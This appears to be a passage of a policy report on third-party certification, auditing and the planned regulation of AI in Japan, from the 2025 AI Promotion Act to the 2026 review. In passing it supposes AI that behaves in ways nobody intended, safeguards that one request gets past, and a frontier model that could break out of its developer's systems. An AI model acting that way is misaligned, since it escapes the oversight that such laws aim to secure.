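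JIPDEC, a Japanese digital policy body, and the AI Governance Association, an industry group, asked the panels AI戦略会議 and AI制度研究会 to describe the standard in the introduction. The panels declined in their published responses to comments because the introduction was about government policy and international governance rather than individual industries.

#### Incentives and levels

The panels argue that an incentive for certified companies would lead more companies to get certified, and that more people would then feel comfortable using AI, the market would grow, and companies would innovate more. The report doesn't specify the incentive. The argument also holds only if the certificate covers the AI that people use, which it wouldn't if the security company had only its billing chatbot certified.

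The panels then suggest features that could make a scheme more effective and sustainable. The scheme could have different levels for different users and purposes, so a system that recommends films might need a less demanding assessment than one that helps doctors. These levels would differ from the four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues later proposed, which describe how much auditors have checked for themselves. The scheme could also reduce the work users must do to confirm a certain level of safety, and include a way to accredit the bodies that evaluate and certify AI.

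The report does not specify who would take part or what criteria the assessors would use. It recommends studying both in detail, with the work of ISO and Japan AISI as the starting point. Until someone chooses the criteria, no one can estimate what a certificate would cost or determine which of the four claims behind "this AI is safe" it could support.

Some products already have to meet safety requirements under other laws, and the panels cite Japan's laws on electrical appliances and medical devices. They want the responsible ministries to deal with AI in such products under existing law first. A general AI certificate would therefore matter most for products that no such law covers, which probably include both the email program and the hacking agent.

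In the subsections before and after the one on certification, the panels recommend laws to obtain information from companies and to investigate serious incidents, but they do not recommend a law on certification. They also do not adopt the suggested duty to undergo audits or the licences Microsoft proposed for computing infrastructure.

### The public comments

The government accepted comments on the draft from December 27, 2024 to January 23, 2025. It received 4,557, of which 4,217 came from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations.

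Individuals wrote mainly about copyright, deepfakes, false information and regulation, and only 50 of their comments were about the subsection on certification. Organisations submitted 340 comments, 15 of them on that subsection. The panels' secretariat still listed certification among the organisations' main concerns, presumably because they also raised it under other headings.

#### Are there standards to audit against?

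Amazon argued that the infrastructure for independent AI audits did not exist. It said that there were no professional standards for auditors, that no body guaranteed the quality of audits, and that many of the necessary technical standards were still under discussion. It expected the quality of audits to vary widely without common criteria. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, also considered audit standards immature and recommended thorough internal impact assessments for high-risk uses instead.

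This objection gets weaker as standards improve, and ISO/IEC 42006 has since addressed a small part of it. Amazon and the Alliance's members would also save money if there were no audits, but they were right about the lack of standards. Britain's technology department identified much the same problem in September 2025.

The electronics company Hitachi thought technical certification by third parties would be extremely difficult, and asked the government to concentrate on certifying how companies manage AI. That would be easier to introduce, but such certificates provide little information about the product itself.

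#### Cost, delay and confidentiality

Bengo4.com (弁護士ドットコム), an online legal services company, opposed creating a certification scheme at all, citing past experience and the difficulty of assessing such new technology. The accounting software company Yayoi did not want any particular certificate to become compulsory, even indirectly, as could happen if every large customer refused to buy from uncertified suppliers.

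Microsoft wanted to limit third-party certification to high-risk uses because the cost could keep start-ups out of the market. It also advised against requiring companies to publish audit results. Without this requirement, companies could protect confidential information, but customers would find it harder to compare companies or notice that an auditor never finds problems. Salesforce worried that slow official reviews could delay new services and updates.

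Two comments pointed out that an assessment can itself cause harm. The cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks warned that information about how AI protects a network could help attackers get around the protection. AiCAN, a Japanese AI company, was concerned that assessors might use detailed data for other purposes. If a system's data cover only a few people or very rare cases, an assessor might identify the people involved. Confidentiality agreements and on-site inspection could reduce these risks, but would also make the assessment more expensive.

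#### Support, with conditions

SoftBank wanted the government to work on certification quickly. It asked for criteria that included explainability, clear responsibilities, cultural fit, the ease of resolving disputes and the location of data and infrastructure. Cultural fit can be a safety matter, since the joint international tests found that safeguards varied in strength between languages. Server location matters for legal control over the system but shows little about how the model behaves. A criterion that rewarded Japanese data centres would also favour SoftBank over many foreign competitors.

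The Nippon Anime & Film Culture Association (NAFCA) had a narrower aim for certification, which it hoped would protect creators' rights and reassure people. It complained that developers' secrecy about their training data had made people distrust generative AI in general, so even a developer that respected those rights had trouble proving it.

One individual mentioned an existing certificate of this kind. The generative AI model Mitsua Likes has a "Fairly Trained" certification showing that its developer had used only licensed training data. An assessor with access to the data and licences can verify this claim because it concerns the past.

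Other supporters discussed what a scheme would need to work. The electronics company NEC expected a shortage of assessors if many companies applied, and wanted more assessor training. JEITA, the electronics industry association, preferred international standards to a purely Japanese scheme, and asked for guidance and subsidies to help small companies get certified. The AI Governance Association proposed different levels of certification for different purposes, along with schemes designed for specific uses.

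The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, expressed both support and opposition. In its full submission, it opposed the passage on incentives for certified companies. It said many of the Japanese government's earlier certification schemes had raised costs or kept start-ups out without encouraging innovation. It also doubted whether any organisation could assess such advanced technology competently and neutrally.

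But a few pages later, the association urged the government to hurry, because ISO and others might introduce international certification sooner than expected and Japanese companies could be at a disadvantage if the country wasn't ready. It therefore wanted a scheme that imposed no excessive burden and gave companies a reason to join. These positions are consistent if the association mainly objected to a scheme designed only for Japan. An international scheme would avoid that problem, though it would not settle who was competent to do the assessments.

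#### The reply to JEITA

The secretariat answered most comments on certification by saying it had noted them for future policy discussions, but it explained why it rejected a suggestion from JEITA. The draft said that people might use certification to assess an AI system's safety if a useful scheme came to exist. JEITA wanted it to say that it was desirable for them to be able to judge the system's safety. The secretariat replied that the passage described only a possibility and did not judge whether it was desirable.

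This reply makes it hard to read the interim report as a commitment to certify AI systems. The report committed the government to very little, which may explain why both supporters and opponents of certification could accept it.

### From the report to the Act

The study group met to discuss the panels' draft on the morning of its release. One member preferred certification based on ISO standards (AI制度研究会, 2024). Another supported starting without penalties, because companies would otherwise focus too much on the exact wording of their duties. The law could then adapt as AI advanced, and the government could consider the next step after seeing how it worked.

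Later that morning, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told ministers to prepare a bill based on the draft. *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) records that a panel member had just called for stronger governance through certification and similar measures. Ishiba promised government guidelines, investigations of malicious cases and support for developing safety criteria and evaluation methods, but did not mention certification. This support could still help a future certification scheme, which would need such criteria and methods.

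The public comments led to several additions, including examples of what the government's guidelines might contain. At the meeting on February 4, the secretariat said that none of the changes altered the substance of the report. One member wanted outside checks on the government too, and proposed that its new central body for AI policy make decisions as openly as possible and that an independent organisation audit the parts involving trade secrets or national security (AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨*, 2025).

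### What the Act contains

On June 4, 2025, the government promulgated the AI Promotion Act and brought part of it into force, according to the Cabinet Office. The rest, including the provisions for a new AI Strategy Headquarters, took effect on September 1.

Two articles of the AI Promotion Act matter most for outside checks. Under Article 16, the government studies how people develop and use AI, including cases in which misuse has violated people's rights. The government can then give companies and others guidance, advice and information. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI in their products, services or other work to cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing.

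Suppose the hacking agent breaks into the steel company's network while the Act applies in this form. Officials can ask the agent's vendor how it tested the safeguards and advise it to improve them. If the vendor answers, officials may learn as much as an auditor would from the same documents, but the Act gives them no power to search its servers for more documents. If the vendor refuses, they can't use the Act to fine it, order it to withdraw the agent or require an outside evaluation before it sells the next version. Other laws, such as those on computer crime, still apply.

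The panels had explained why they preferred to use penalties sparingly. Penalties make a law easier to enforce but can hold back the industry. Lawmakers also have to define precisely what is forbidden, which takes time and makes the law less flexible. The panels added that Japanese companies generally take compliance seriously, so a new regulation might make them more cautious than necessary.

JEITA objected that the argument relied on the habits of Japanese companies, even though foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan. Many individuals wanted a law with penalties because they considered guidelines and existing laws inadequate. The Japan Association of New Economy thought that legal duties without penalties would be effective enough, and the Act largely follows that view. A government working group is now reconsidering it.

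Companies could still get certified voluntarily after the Act came into force, for example under ISO/IEC 42001. But the Act included none of the incentives the panels had suggested, and buyers who wanted a certified supplier had to ask for one themselves.

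## Certification schemes operating or being designed in Japan

A buyer in Japan looking for a certified AI supplier may now find at least three different certificates. They cover how an organisation manages AI or what a cloud provider discloses about its service, and none of them shows that a system passed a test. A working group at Japan AISI is considering a scheme that would also assess the system and the people who work with it, but nobody has decided who would own the scheme.

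### ISO/IEC 42001 with Japanese accreditation

On August 20, 2025, the Japanese Standards Association published JIS Q 42001, a Japanese translation of ISO/IEC 42001 with the same requirements. JIS Q 42006, the translation of ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the rules for certification bodies, followed on August 20, 2026. ISMS-AC, the accreditation body, had already begun taking applications on July 8, 2025, the day after ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, and its accreditation criteria use the international text unchanged.

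SGS Japan and TÜV Rheinland Japan became the first two accredited certification bodies on January 14, 2026, according to JIPDEC's *ISMS-ACが国内の認証機関に対して初の AIMS認定！* (2026). TÜV Rheinland Japan belongs to the German group that assessed the breast-implant maker PIP. ISMS-AC's *Overview of the AIMS conformity assessment scheme* states that the scheme also provides for bodies that certify individual auditors.

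Few companies have used the scheme so far. ISMS-AC's *2025 年度事業報告書*, its annual report, counts four organisations with an AI management certificate from an accredited body on March 31, 2026, against 8,470 for information security. The AI scheme had been issuing accredited certificates for only eleven weeks by then, so the comparison is a little unfair. But the information security scheme also started faster, with 144 certified organisations at the end of its first fiscal year and 1,583 three years later, according to a chart from ISMS-AC (2026).

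One likely reason is that customers ask for the information security certificate. ISMS-AC lists meeting tender conditions among the certificate's benefits, so a company without it may be unable to bid for some contracts. If public bodies or large manufacturers started to ask for ISO/IEC 42001 in the same way, the number of certifications to that standard would probably rise quickly, whether or not they made AI systems safer.

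The figure of four may also undercount certified organisations in Japan. Certification bodies can seek accreditation abroad, and ISMS-AC reports competition from accreditation bodies that operate globally. The IT company NTT DATA obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2025, two months before ISMS-AC accredited anyone. JQA, a large Japanese certification body, began offering ISO/IEC 42001 audits in January 2026 but was not one of the two bodies that ISMS-AC had accredited by the end of March. Buyers should therefore check whether the body that issued a certificate is accredited, and by whom.

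The scope of a certificate also matters to the buyer. 伏田 (2026), in *ISO/IEC 42001 認証事例紹介*, describes NTT DATA's certificate from inside the company. The certificate covers the development and supply of one product, a generative AI assistant called LITRON. It supports the claim that NTT DATA follows a process for that assistant, but it doesn't cover the company's other AI work or show how often the assistant is wrong.

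### The Japan Deep Learning Association's C certification

JDLA, whose study group began examining who should evaluate AI in 2020, now issues a certificate of its own. The "C" in C certification stands for "core". 日経ビジネス電子版's *AIガバナンス第三者認証制度「C認証」がスタート* is a sponsored interview with JDLA's chair, Yutaka Matsuo, who explains that companies often ask what exactly they are supposed to do about AI governance. C certification gives them four things to do first:

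1. Find out which AI the organisation uses.
2. Set up a unit to deal with the risks.
3. Assess the risks.
4. Respond to them.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires all this and more, including internal audits and management reviews. Matsuo wants companies of every size to adopt the shorter list.

Suppose the car parts maker applies. Its IT department knows about the agent that searches the factory software for security holes, but not about the chatbot that somebody in purchasing has connected to the order system. Matsuo gives AI that is used without the organisation's knowledge and linked to its internal systems as an example of what companies need to watch for. A decent inventory would find the chatbot, and for a company that uses AI but doesn't build it, that may be more useful than a long manual.

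But the inventory is only accurate on the day someone makes it. Without a required internal audit, nobody in the company has to check six months later whether the purchasing department has connected something else. Like ISO/IEC 42001, C certification therefore supports the claim that a company follows a process, but a weaker version of it. If the agent broke into the steel company's network, the certificate would be some evidence that the parts maker had known it was running the agent and had put someone in charge of the risk. Matsuo sees this as one of the certificate's uses, because after an accident a company can show that it had been keeping track of its AI and then explain what went wrong, though the steel company might give this less weight.

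C certification is stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 in one respect, because JDLA certifies a whole legal entity. The hypothetical security company could not get a certificate for its billing chatbot and leave out the hacking agent. It could still move the agent into a subsidiary, which is a separate legal entity.

#### Consultants, price and uptake

To be certified by JDLA, a company must first work with a registered consulting firm, which looks at the company's current arrangements and helps improve them. The company then applies to JDLA, which reviews the application and grants the certificate. According to Matsuo, the scheme involves consultants because a company's own description of its governance needs an objective check.

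The consultant has a conflict of interest, because it has helped to build the arrangements and its client wants the certificate. ISO/IEC 42006 bars a certification body from advising its clients on AI management for much the same reason. JDLA keeps consulting and certification in different organisations, but the registered consultants are all JDLA members, so every refusal would disappoint a member's client. JDLA also writes the criteria, registers the consultants and decides on the certificate, and no accreditation body like ISMS-AC checks its work. How much this matters depends on how closely JDLA examines what the consultants send it. A few published refusals would be some evidence of close examination.

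Matsuo does not give a price, a period of validity or the number of certified organisations in the interview. Applicants will pay the consultant's fee as well as anything JDLA charges, and the total could matter to the small companies JDLA hopes to attract. The Tokyo management consultancy IGPI, an early holder, announced its certificate on August 4, 2026. IGPI's *経営共創基盤、「C認証（AI Governance Core Certification）」を取得* (2026) describes the scheme as JDLA's first third-party certification, open to municipalities as well as companies.

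### Certified disclosure for cloud services

The Japan Cloud Industry Association (ASPIC) runs an older scheme. Since April 2022, it has certified that providers of AI cloud services disclose information about safety and reliability in line with a guideline from the communications ministry. Uptake was slow. *生成 AI 活用 SaaS を初認定！* (2025) announced the first certified service using generative AI in February 2025. This was only the fourth certificate in the AI category, out of 327 services certified by ASPIC across all categories.

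On July 1, 2026, ASPIC started a separate scheme for cloud services that use generative AI. It wrote its own guideline for this scheme, drawing on the government's *AI Guidelines for Business*, Japan AISI's guide to evaluating AI safety, the Hiroshima code of conduct and ISO/IEC 42001.

J-CAST ニュース's *ASPIC、生成AI利用クラウドサービスの安全性を認定する新制度を開始* (2026) reproduces the announcement, whose headline refers to certifying the *safety* of these services. The scheme's full name refers to certifying *information disclosure*, which is very different. The email firm would disclose its error rate just as fully by reporting that its program misfiles 5% of urgent messages as by reporting 0.8%. ASPIC also uses the word *nintei*, which in conformity assessment means accreditation, although it is attesting to what a provider does and not to an assessor's competence.

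Of the four claims behind "this AI is safe", this certificate comes closest to the claim that a company's own safety statements are true. It gets the company to make those statements in a form that buyers can compare, but it does not establish that they are true. That requires comparing them with the provider's records or testing the service.

### What Japan AISI's working group concluded

In 2025, the conformity assessment working group at Japan AISI (AIセーフティ・インスティテュート) began studying what kind of scheme would suit AI better. AISI published the group's report on April 23, 2026. The report starts from the premise that neither an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate nor separate, one-off assessments are enough for services that keep changing and often involve many companies.

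The group's members in its first year came from six organisations: the accreditation bodies JAB and ISMS-AC, the accreditation centre of the public institute NITE, the Japanese Standards Association, JQA, and the public research institute AIST. They know the field thoroughly, but most earn their income from standards, accreditation or certification, and none represented the AI companies that would have to pay for a new scheme or the customers who would rely on it. Japan AISI (2025) planned for certification bodies, laboratories and organisations that undergo assessment to join from the second year, and aimed for a draft scheme that all sides could accept. The April report keeps to this plan but commits only to considering whether to start the design.

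The members also wanted to avoid a scheme that works only in Japan. They recommend using international standards and assume any scheme has to fit the country's reliance on guidelines and voluntary action. Their remit includes self-assessment methods for companies, so their work may lead only partly to third-party certification, or not at all.

#### A robot waiter and its manager

For its test case, the group chose *human-machine teaming*, in which people and AI work together to provide a service. It expected ordinary conformity assessment to be difficult here, because certificates for products or for people don't cover what the two do together. Japan is also leading work on an international standard for such teams, ISO/IEC 25589, which gives the group expertise and the country a commercial interest in the subject becoming important. A related government research programme has the task of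 finding a "winning scenario" for Japan in AI conformity assessment.

One of the group's examples is a robot that carries food in a restaurant. The robot and the manager who supervises it form the team that serves the customers. A customer may step into the robot's path without warning.

The members listed six things that an assessor could examine, and did not agree that all six were worth examining.

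| Object | What members wanted to check | Doubts they raised |
|---|---|---|
| Service | Whether what reaches the customer is accurate, safe and open to explanation | "Appropriate" is hard to measure, and services differ too much for common tests |
| Machine | Whether the AI behaves predictably and gives the person useful information | The requirements may have to vary with how much the machine decides for itself |
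| Person | Whether the person understands the AI and can judge its decisions | Testing knowledge and skill may not be enough, and certification may be the wrong tool |
| Team | Whether working together raises productivity, how far people depend on the AI, and who is responsible | Customers care little about it, so other checks could cover it |
| Organisation | How it manages the AI's training, plans for its staff and divides responsibility | The check has to fit with ISO/IEC 42001 |
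| Interaction | How the person and the machine divide the work | The same doubt as for the team |

Most members thought that the safety of the service is what ultimately matters, and that the other five objects matter because they affect it. The report suggests one possible combination, in which the organisation is assessed under ISO/IEC 42001, with the team and the interaction counted as part of it, and this assessment is linked to separate ones of the machine and the person. This goes further than Joint Certification, which pairs the organisation with the system. *AI規正論2.0* (新保, 2025), a set of slides by a Keio University professor, also argues for certifying products and management systems together.

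The weak point is probably the decision to treat the team and the interaction as part of the organisation. Suppose the robot stops and alerts the manager whenever it is unsure whether the way is clear. It does this perfectly in the laboratory, and in a practice session the manager handles every alert correctly, taking 40 seconds over each. At lunchtime the restaurant runs six robots, and each sends an alert every three minutes. Handling an hour's 120 alerts would take the manager 80 minutes, so by half past twelve the manager is pressing "continue" without looking.

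The machine and the person would both pass their assessments here, because the failure lies in how they share the work. Customers don't care about the team as such, but this failure could injure them if the machine hits them while carrying hot soup. An auditor of the organisation might catch the problem by observing the restaurant at noon, but could also miss it by only reading the staffing plan and finding a trained manager on every shift. If a scheme treats the team as part of the organisation, it needs to specify what the auditor has to measure there, such as the number of alerts one person gets at the busiest time.

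The assessment of the machine is also unfinished. The group hopes to link ISO/IEC 42001 to a certificate for AI systems, but the framework for such certificates, ISO/IEC 42007, is still a draft and won't set pass marks. Somebody would have to decide how quickly the robot must stop and how many customers it may miss.

#### One grade for the whole service

In the longer term, the group also wants to assess relationships between organisations. The restaurant may lease its robots from one company, which buys the software from another, and a fault in a software update can reach the restaurant through both. The group would repeat the assessment throughout the life of the service. It would also consider voluntary efforts, such as following government guidelines or reporting under the Hiroshima framework. It might then combine the results into a single grade.

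A grade would be much easier for a diner to understand than a folder of certificates, but it is difficult to decide how to calculate it. Suppose the assessors score each part out of five, and a restaurant gets five for its organisation, five for its manager and two for its robots. Averaging the scores gives the restaurant a four, which would look good to diners. Using the lowest score gives it a two. The second method seems better for safety, because a well-run office does not help a robot see a child, but it also means that a restaurant with poor robots cannot raise its grade by training its manager.

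The group has not chosen a method or decided what a grade would measure. A diner who sees a four on the door will think the restaurant is fairly safe. But if the grade reflects how thoroughly the assessors checked, as an AI Assurance Level would, a restaurant with dangerous robots could also display a four after a fairly thorough check.

### JC-STAR, a precedent for connected devices

JC-STAR is a Japanese security label for routers and other network-connected devices, which change after sale. Its requirements include rules on passwords, software updates, vulnerability handling and logging. The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), the public body that certifies products under the Common Criteria, runs the scheme. Registered laboratories and other assessors examine the devices, and NITE accredits laboratories for this work. JQA also offers its services as an assessor. The first labelled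 products had only begun to appear when AIセーフティ・インスティテュート described the scheme in April 2026.

JC-STAR has an owner, written requirements, and a way to check its assessors, which are most of the things an AI scheme lacks. Its requirements also refer to international technical standards, which should make the label easier to explain abroad. The label supports a more useful claim than certificates for organisations do, because it applies to the device the customer buys.

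Much of this is due to the kind of product the scheme covers. A tester can find out fairly quickly whether a router accepts "admin" as a password or keeps a log of who changed its settings. A label for the hacking agent could include some useful requirements that are just as definite, such as that it logs every connection, that the customer can stop it at once, and that the vendor has an address for reporting faults. But the steel company mainly wants to know whether the agent will stay out of the company's network, and a tester needs thousands of trials and some skilled attackers to learn anything about that.

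The ability to install updates is one of the criteria for giving a router the JC-STAR label, since an update usually closes a security hole without changing what the router does. An update to an AI agent can close a hole but also change how the agent behaves in other situations, so a label modelled on JC-STAR would need an extra rule for deciding which updates require new tests.

### Auditing and insurance at AIST

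AIST, one of the working group's members, also hosts the AI Quality Management Initiative, where companies can work together on problems too difficult for one company alone. The initiative's *WG3* describes a group that is meant to work out which services a market for trustworthy AI needs, such as tools, auditing and insurance, and how they should fit together. The group is also meant to help put certification schemes into practice and consider training and qualifications. *WG3* lists these tasks without giving criteria or a timetable.

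AIST first published technical guidelines on managing the quality of machine learning in 2020, and published guidelines for generative AI in 2025. They organise quality targets, measurements, tests and monitoring during use, which is the kind of material a scheme owner would need to assess the AI system itself.

Insurance is the most interesting item on the Initiative's list because an insurer has to put a price on the harm that failures cause, and an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor does not. If the hacking agent takes part in eight break-ins a year and each costs its victim an average of ¥50 million, an insurer that covers the security company's liability can expect to pay about ¥400 million a year. It would charge more than that or refuse cover. The email firm, with the same certificate and the same failure rate, would probably pay far less. A buyer could then learn from the premiums that the hacking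 agent's failures do more damage, which the certificates don't show.

The insurer also has a reason to want strict tests, unlike an auditor who wants to keep a client, because it pays for the failures they miss. An insurer can only set a sensible premium if it knows roughly how often failures happen and what they cost, and there are still few records of AI failures. It also needs failures to be reasonably independent. If a thousand companies use the same model and an attacker finds a request that gets past its safeguards, they may all claim in the same week. The insurer would then want either a very high premium or a clause excluding exactly the event its customers were worried about.

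### Nobody owns the scheme yet

Most of the open questions about a Japanese scheme for AI services are for a scheme owner to decide, including what limit to set for the robots, how to combine the scores, and when an update requires a new assessment. The working group concluded that choosing the owner was outside the scope of its work and would have to involve the ministries concerned. As of its April report, there was no candidate, so companies had no one to ask what the scheme would require.

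Certification schemes can have very different owners. A public body, IPA, runs JC-STAR. A scheme for drone services, which JQA helped to start, is named after an association, DSPA. NITE accredits certification bodies for textiles under a scheme owned by an outside organisation, Textile Exchange, and others for biomass fuel under a scheme run by a Japanese association. JDLA, also an association, sets its own rules for its C certification.

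An association can move quickly and knows the business, but it depends on members who may have to meet the criteria, and they will not welcome a limit that half of them fail. A public body is better placed to set and defend such a limit, particularly if the grade is meant to protect people who never chose the service, like the steel company, but it may be slower to revise the rules when the technology changes. IPA would be a natural candidate because of its experience with JC-STAR, and the 2026 review of the AI Promotion Act covers whether to give Japan AISI a wider legal role. A body that both writes the rules and runs the tests would need someone else to check its work, as JDLA does now.

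The group can make progress without an owner. The accompanying government research programme plans to run pilot assessments and a course to train specialists, after a first year of surveys and strategy. A pilot in a real restaurant would show whether assessors can measure the load on a manager at lunchtime, and how much that costs. It would not determine how many alerts an hour are acceptable. Until somebody has the authority to decide that, passing the pilot would show only that a restaurant can be assessed.

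## Japan's 2026 review of the AI Promotion Act

In autumn 2026 the Japanese government began to consider powers that the AI Promotion Act had left out. A Cabinet Office working group wants providers of high-performance AI to take safety measures and report to the state, and officials to be able to issue recommendations and orders. Under its proposals, the state and Japan AISI would do the checking. The proposals so far don't mention private auditors or certifiers.

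### Why the review began

The Act requires the government to review how the law is working as international and social conditions change, and to act if necessary. More capable models made this review urgent. In *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (*AI White Paper 2.0*, 2026), published on May 19, a subcommittee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party argued that Japan could no longer wait for a serious accident before starting to draft a law. It also cited Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find large numbers of unknown vulnerabilities in major software on its own. For security reasons, Anthropic had decided in April not to release the model to the public.

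By October 22 the review was on the agenda of a new government council on AI and digital reform, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *AI・デジタル改革推進会議が初会合*. The working group first met on October 28. According to 日本時事新聞, the government set it up because of growing concern that high-performance AI could put lives in serious danger through misuse or unexpected behavior.

George Shishido, a professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the group. The other six members are:

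- Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University
- Naoaki Okazaki, a professor at the Institute of Science Tokyo
- the lawyers Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura
- Yosuke Okada, chief executive of ABEJA, the AI company that asked in 2024 for red-teaming standards smaller companies could meet
- Miho Naganuma of Keidanren, Japan's main business federation

Ikegai, Tonomura and Atsushi Okada also belonged to the ruling party's working group for the white paper and helped write the group's February 2024 outline of a law, *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*. None of the seven comes from a certification body or an outside evaluator. Japan AISI's working group on conformity assessment has the opposite problem, since almost all its members come from standards, accreditation and certification.

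The minutes of the first meeting record opinions without naming the speakers. One member thought that Article 16, under which the government collects information and gives advice, worked in some areas but not in others, and that binding law might now be necessary for some disclosures. Another pointed out that Article 16 assumes someone's rights have already been violated, so it is unclear whether officials can ask for reports when a violation is only likely. Sector laws mostly regulate AI close to where people use it, which leaves development and experiments without rules.

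Other members wanted restraint. One warned that companies would hold back if they couldn't tell whether the law applied to them.

### The duties and penalties in the outline

At the second meeting, on November 11, the secretariat presented a grid that divided AI systems into those above and below a certain capability, and risks into a specified group and all others. The secretariat saw a strong need for new binding law only where high capability was combined with a specified risk. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with the other three combinations.

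The outline followed on November 18. The members considered it by correspondence instead of meeting. According to a later 日本時事新聞 article, it lists five things for the law to contain:

1. Providers must take measures to keep people safe from the risks of their AI.
2. They must report serious harm, and must also report when the state asks them to.
3. The state can recommend safety measures and order companies to take them.
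4. Companies that break the reporting duty or defy an order face penalties.
5. Japan AISI gets a larger role.

The group calls these penalties indirect because a company would be punished for refusing to cooperate once officials step in, not for neglecting safety itself. In one passage the group also wants to penalise companies that ignore a recommendation, although its list mentions only reports and orders. A recommendation is effectively an order if ignoring it can lead to a fine, so the final bill needs to settle whether companies can be penalised for this.

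At the October meeting, members raised the possibility of emergency orders and direct punishment where public safety is at stake. The outline rejects direct punishment for developing or using AI. The group considers it inappropriate to regulate AI development and use themselves, and wants to keep the national policy of promoting both. It also wants the rules to fit with those of other countries and to protect trade secrets.

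### Which providers the law would cover

The outline limits the law in three ways. First, the law would cover only AI that causes serious social disruption, either because someone misuses it, for example for a cyberattack or for terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or because it behaves unexpectedly. Existing laws and guidelines would still cover software that ranks job applicants unfairly.

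The second limit is capability. The law would apply only to AI that could play a central part in causing such harm, and the group is considering an exemption for services whose design makes them low-risk, such as those built for one narrow purpose. The email firm's sorting program would probably qualify, but the hacking agent probably would not, because its narrow purpose is breaking into networks.

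The group has not set a capability threshold. The secretariat's papers compare the EU AI Act with American state laws. The EU Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations pose a systemic risk, while the state laws start at 10²⁶. One member expected the computation needed to fall and wanted to measure capabilities as well. This would be more accurate, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law applied to it. If the provider does the testing, a careless test could miss a dangerous ability and leave the model outside the law. The choice of tester therefore matters almost as much as the threshold, and the outline leaves both open.

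The final condition is that the service has a certain level of use in Japan. The group wants foreign services that meet this condition to have the same duties as domestic ones, but does not say how many users that requires.

The outline addresses companies that provide information-processing services using AI. A frontier developer that let only its own staff use its strongest model would not be providing a service with it, so the developer might have no duties for that model, even if the model could break out of the company's systems.

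### The draft bill of November 27

Nine days after the outline, a government panel set out a draft bill. Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) that the government aims to finalise the bill early and submit it to the Diet. A longer version of the report, Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), lists incident reports, recommendations, orders and punishment for companies that disobey orders, but does not mention a penalty for ignoring a recommendation.

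Jiji describes the safety duty as a duty to prevent cyberattacks, which is narrower than the outline. The news agency Kyodo describes it more broadly. *日本拟修改人工智能法* (IT之家, 2026), which relays Kyodo's report, says the bill covers companies that develop and operate high-performance AI and responds to threats such as AI behaving in ways nobody intended. If the final text includes "develop", the law might also cover models that a company uses only internally.

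*Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) gives details that Jiji does not: on-site inspections of companies with inadequate safety measures, fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) for disobeying orders, and up to a year in prison for individuals. These come from a single technology news site and need confirmation. If the fine is right, it is lower than the $1 million maximum that the secretariat's papers give for California, and would be about 0.13% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million.

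Inspections, which the current Act doesn't provide for, could matter more than the fine.

### A provider that skips its safety tests

Suppose the bill passes in roughly this form and covers the security company's hacking agent. In March the company releases a new version of the agent and skips the misuse tests to meet the launch date, so nobody knows that the share of misuse attempts that succeed has risen from 0.8% to 3%.

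If the law counts testing among the required safety measures, the company has broken its duty. But it faces no penalty, and officials have no reason to check. An outside evaluation, which the outline doesn't require, would help most in this case. In 1,000 misuse attempts, an evaluator could expect about 30 successes instead of 8, and the company could fix the safeguards before any customer had the new version.

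In May a customer uses the agent to break into the steel company's network and shut down a furnace. The security company has to report the harm, and officials ask for its test results. At this stage it can face a penalty if it refuses. Suppose it instead sends the results for the previous version without saying so. Officials may accept them because the papers look fine. An auditor with access to the security company's servers would discover that the March version has no test logs. Government inspectors could discover this too, if the law lets them look and they know what to look for.

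Once officials know about the missing tests, they recommend that the company test the agent and strengthen its safeguards. The furnace shows that one customer succeeded, but not how easily another could. Japan AISI or an outside evaluator could find that out by running the tests the company skipped. If the company replied that 3% is acceptable for this kind of product, officials would need a limit to compare it with, and the outline doesn't contain one.

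Suppose the company keeps selling the agent unchanged, and the state orders it to act. If the order only requires "safety tests", the company can comply by running a few careless ones. Officials could check compliance more easily if the order required the agent to withstand 80 hours of attempts by two experienced testers to misuse it. The result would not be worth much unless the testers were independent of the company.

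The company pays a penalty only if it defies the order, so if it obeys in July, it pays nothing under this law for having skipped the tests in March. Suppose testing costs ¥20 million per release, and one untested release in ten leads to an incident. Over ten releases, the company saves ¥200 million by skipping the tests, and it can still avoid every fine by cooperating after the incident. It may lose customers or have to compensate the steel company, but those risks exist without the new law.

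There is still a good argument for indirect penalties. Direct penalties would need the kind of precise definition that the expert panels warned about in 2025, and evaluators haven't agreed on what good testing is. An order to one company can specify what that company must do.

### What Japan AISI might do

Before this review, the government already planned to have Japan AISI evaluate models. Cabinet Office slides, *ＡＩ法に基づく指針骨子（案）の概要*, describe technical evaluations based on the government's voluntary guidelines, including the one it prepares under Article 13 of the Act. The working group's outline proposes writing a larger role for Japan AISI into law, but leaves the extent of that role to be decided later.

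What Japan AISI could check depends largely on its access. With an ordinary customer account, it could rerun the misuse tests on the hacking agent after its release. It could check the company's test records only if the law let it see the information officials collect. It would need access to an unreleased version to find the weak safeguards before the March launch, but companies such as Google have argued against duties before release.

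Staffing is the other constraint. Assessing five developers twice a year, at the scale of METR's assessment at Anthropic, would take about 270 person-weeks a year, or six of Japan AISI's 31 staff working full time for 45 weeks. The white paper recommends expanding Japan AISI with UK AISI as the benchmark, bringing in more officials from other ministries and paying high, flexible salaries to technical experts. It also recommends that the government at least double the Cabinet Office team that administers the Act.

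### Private auditors and certifiers in the proposals

日本時事新聞's accounts of the November 18 outline and the October minutes mention no task for a private auditor or certifier, and neither does Jiji's report on the draft bill. In these accounts, the state receives the reports and issues the orders, and Japan AISI is the only evaluator with a role.

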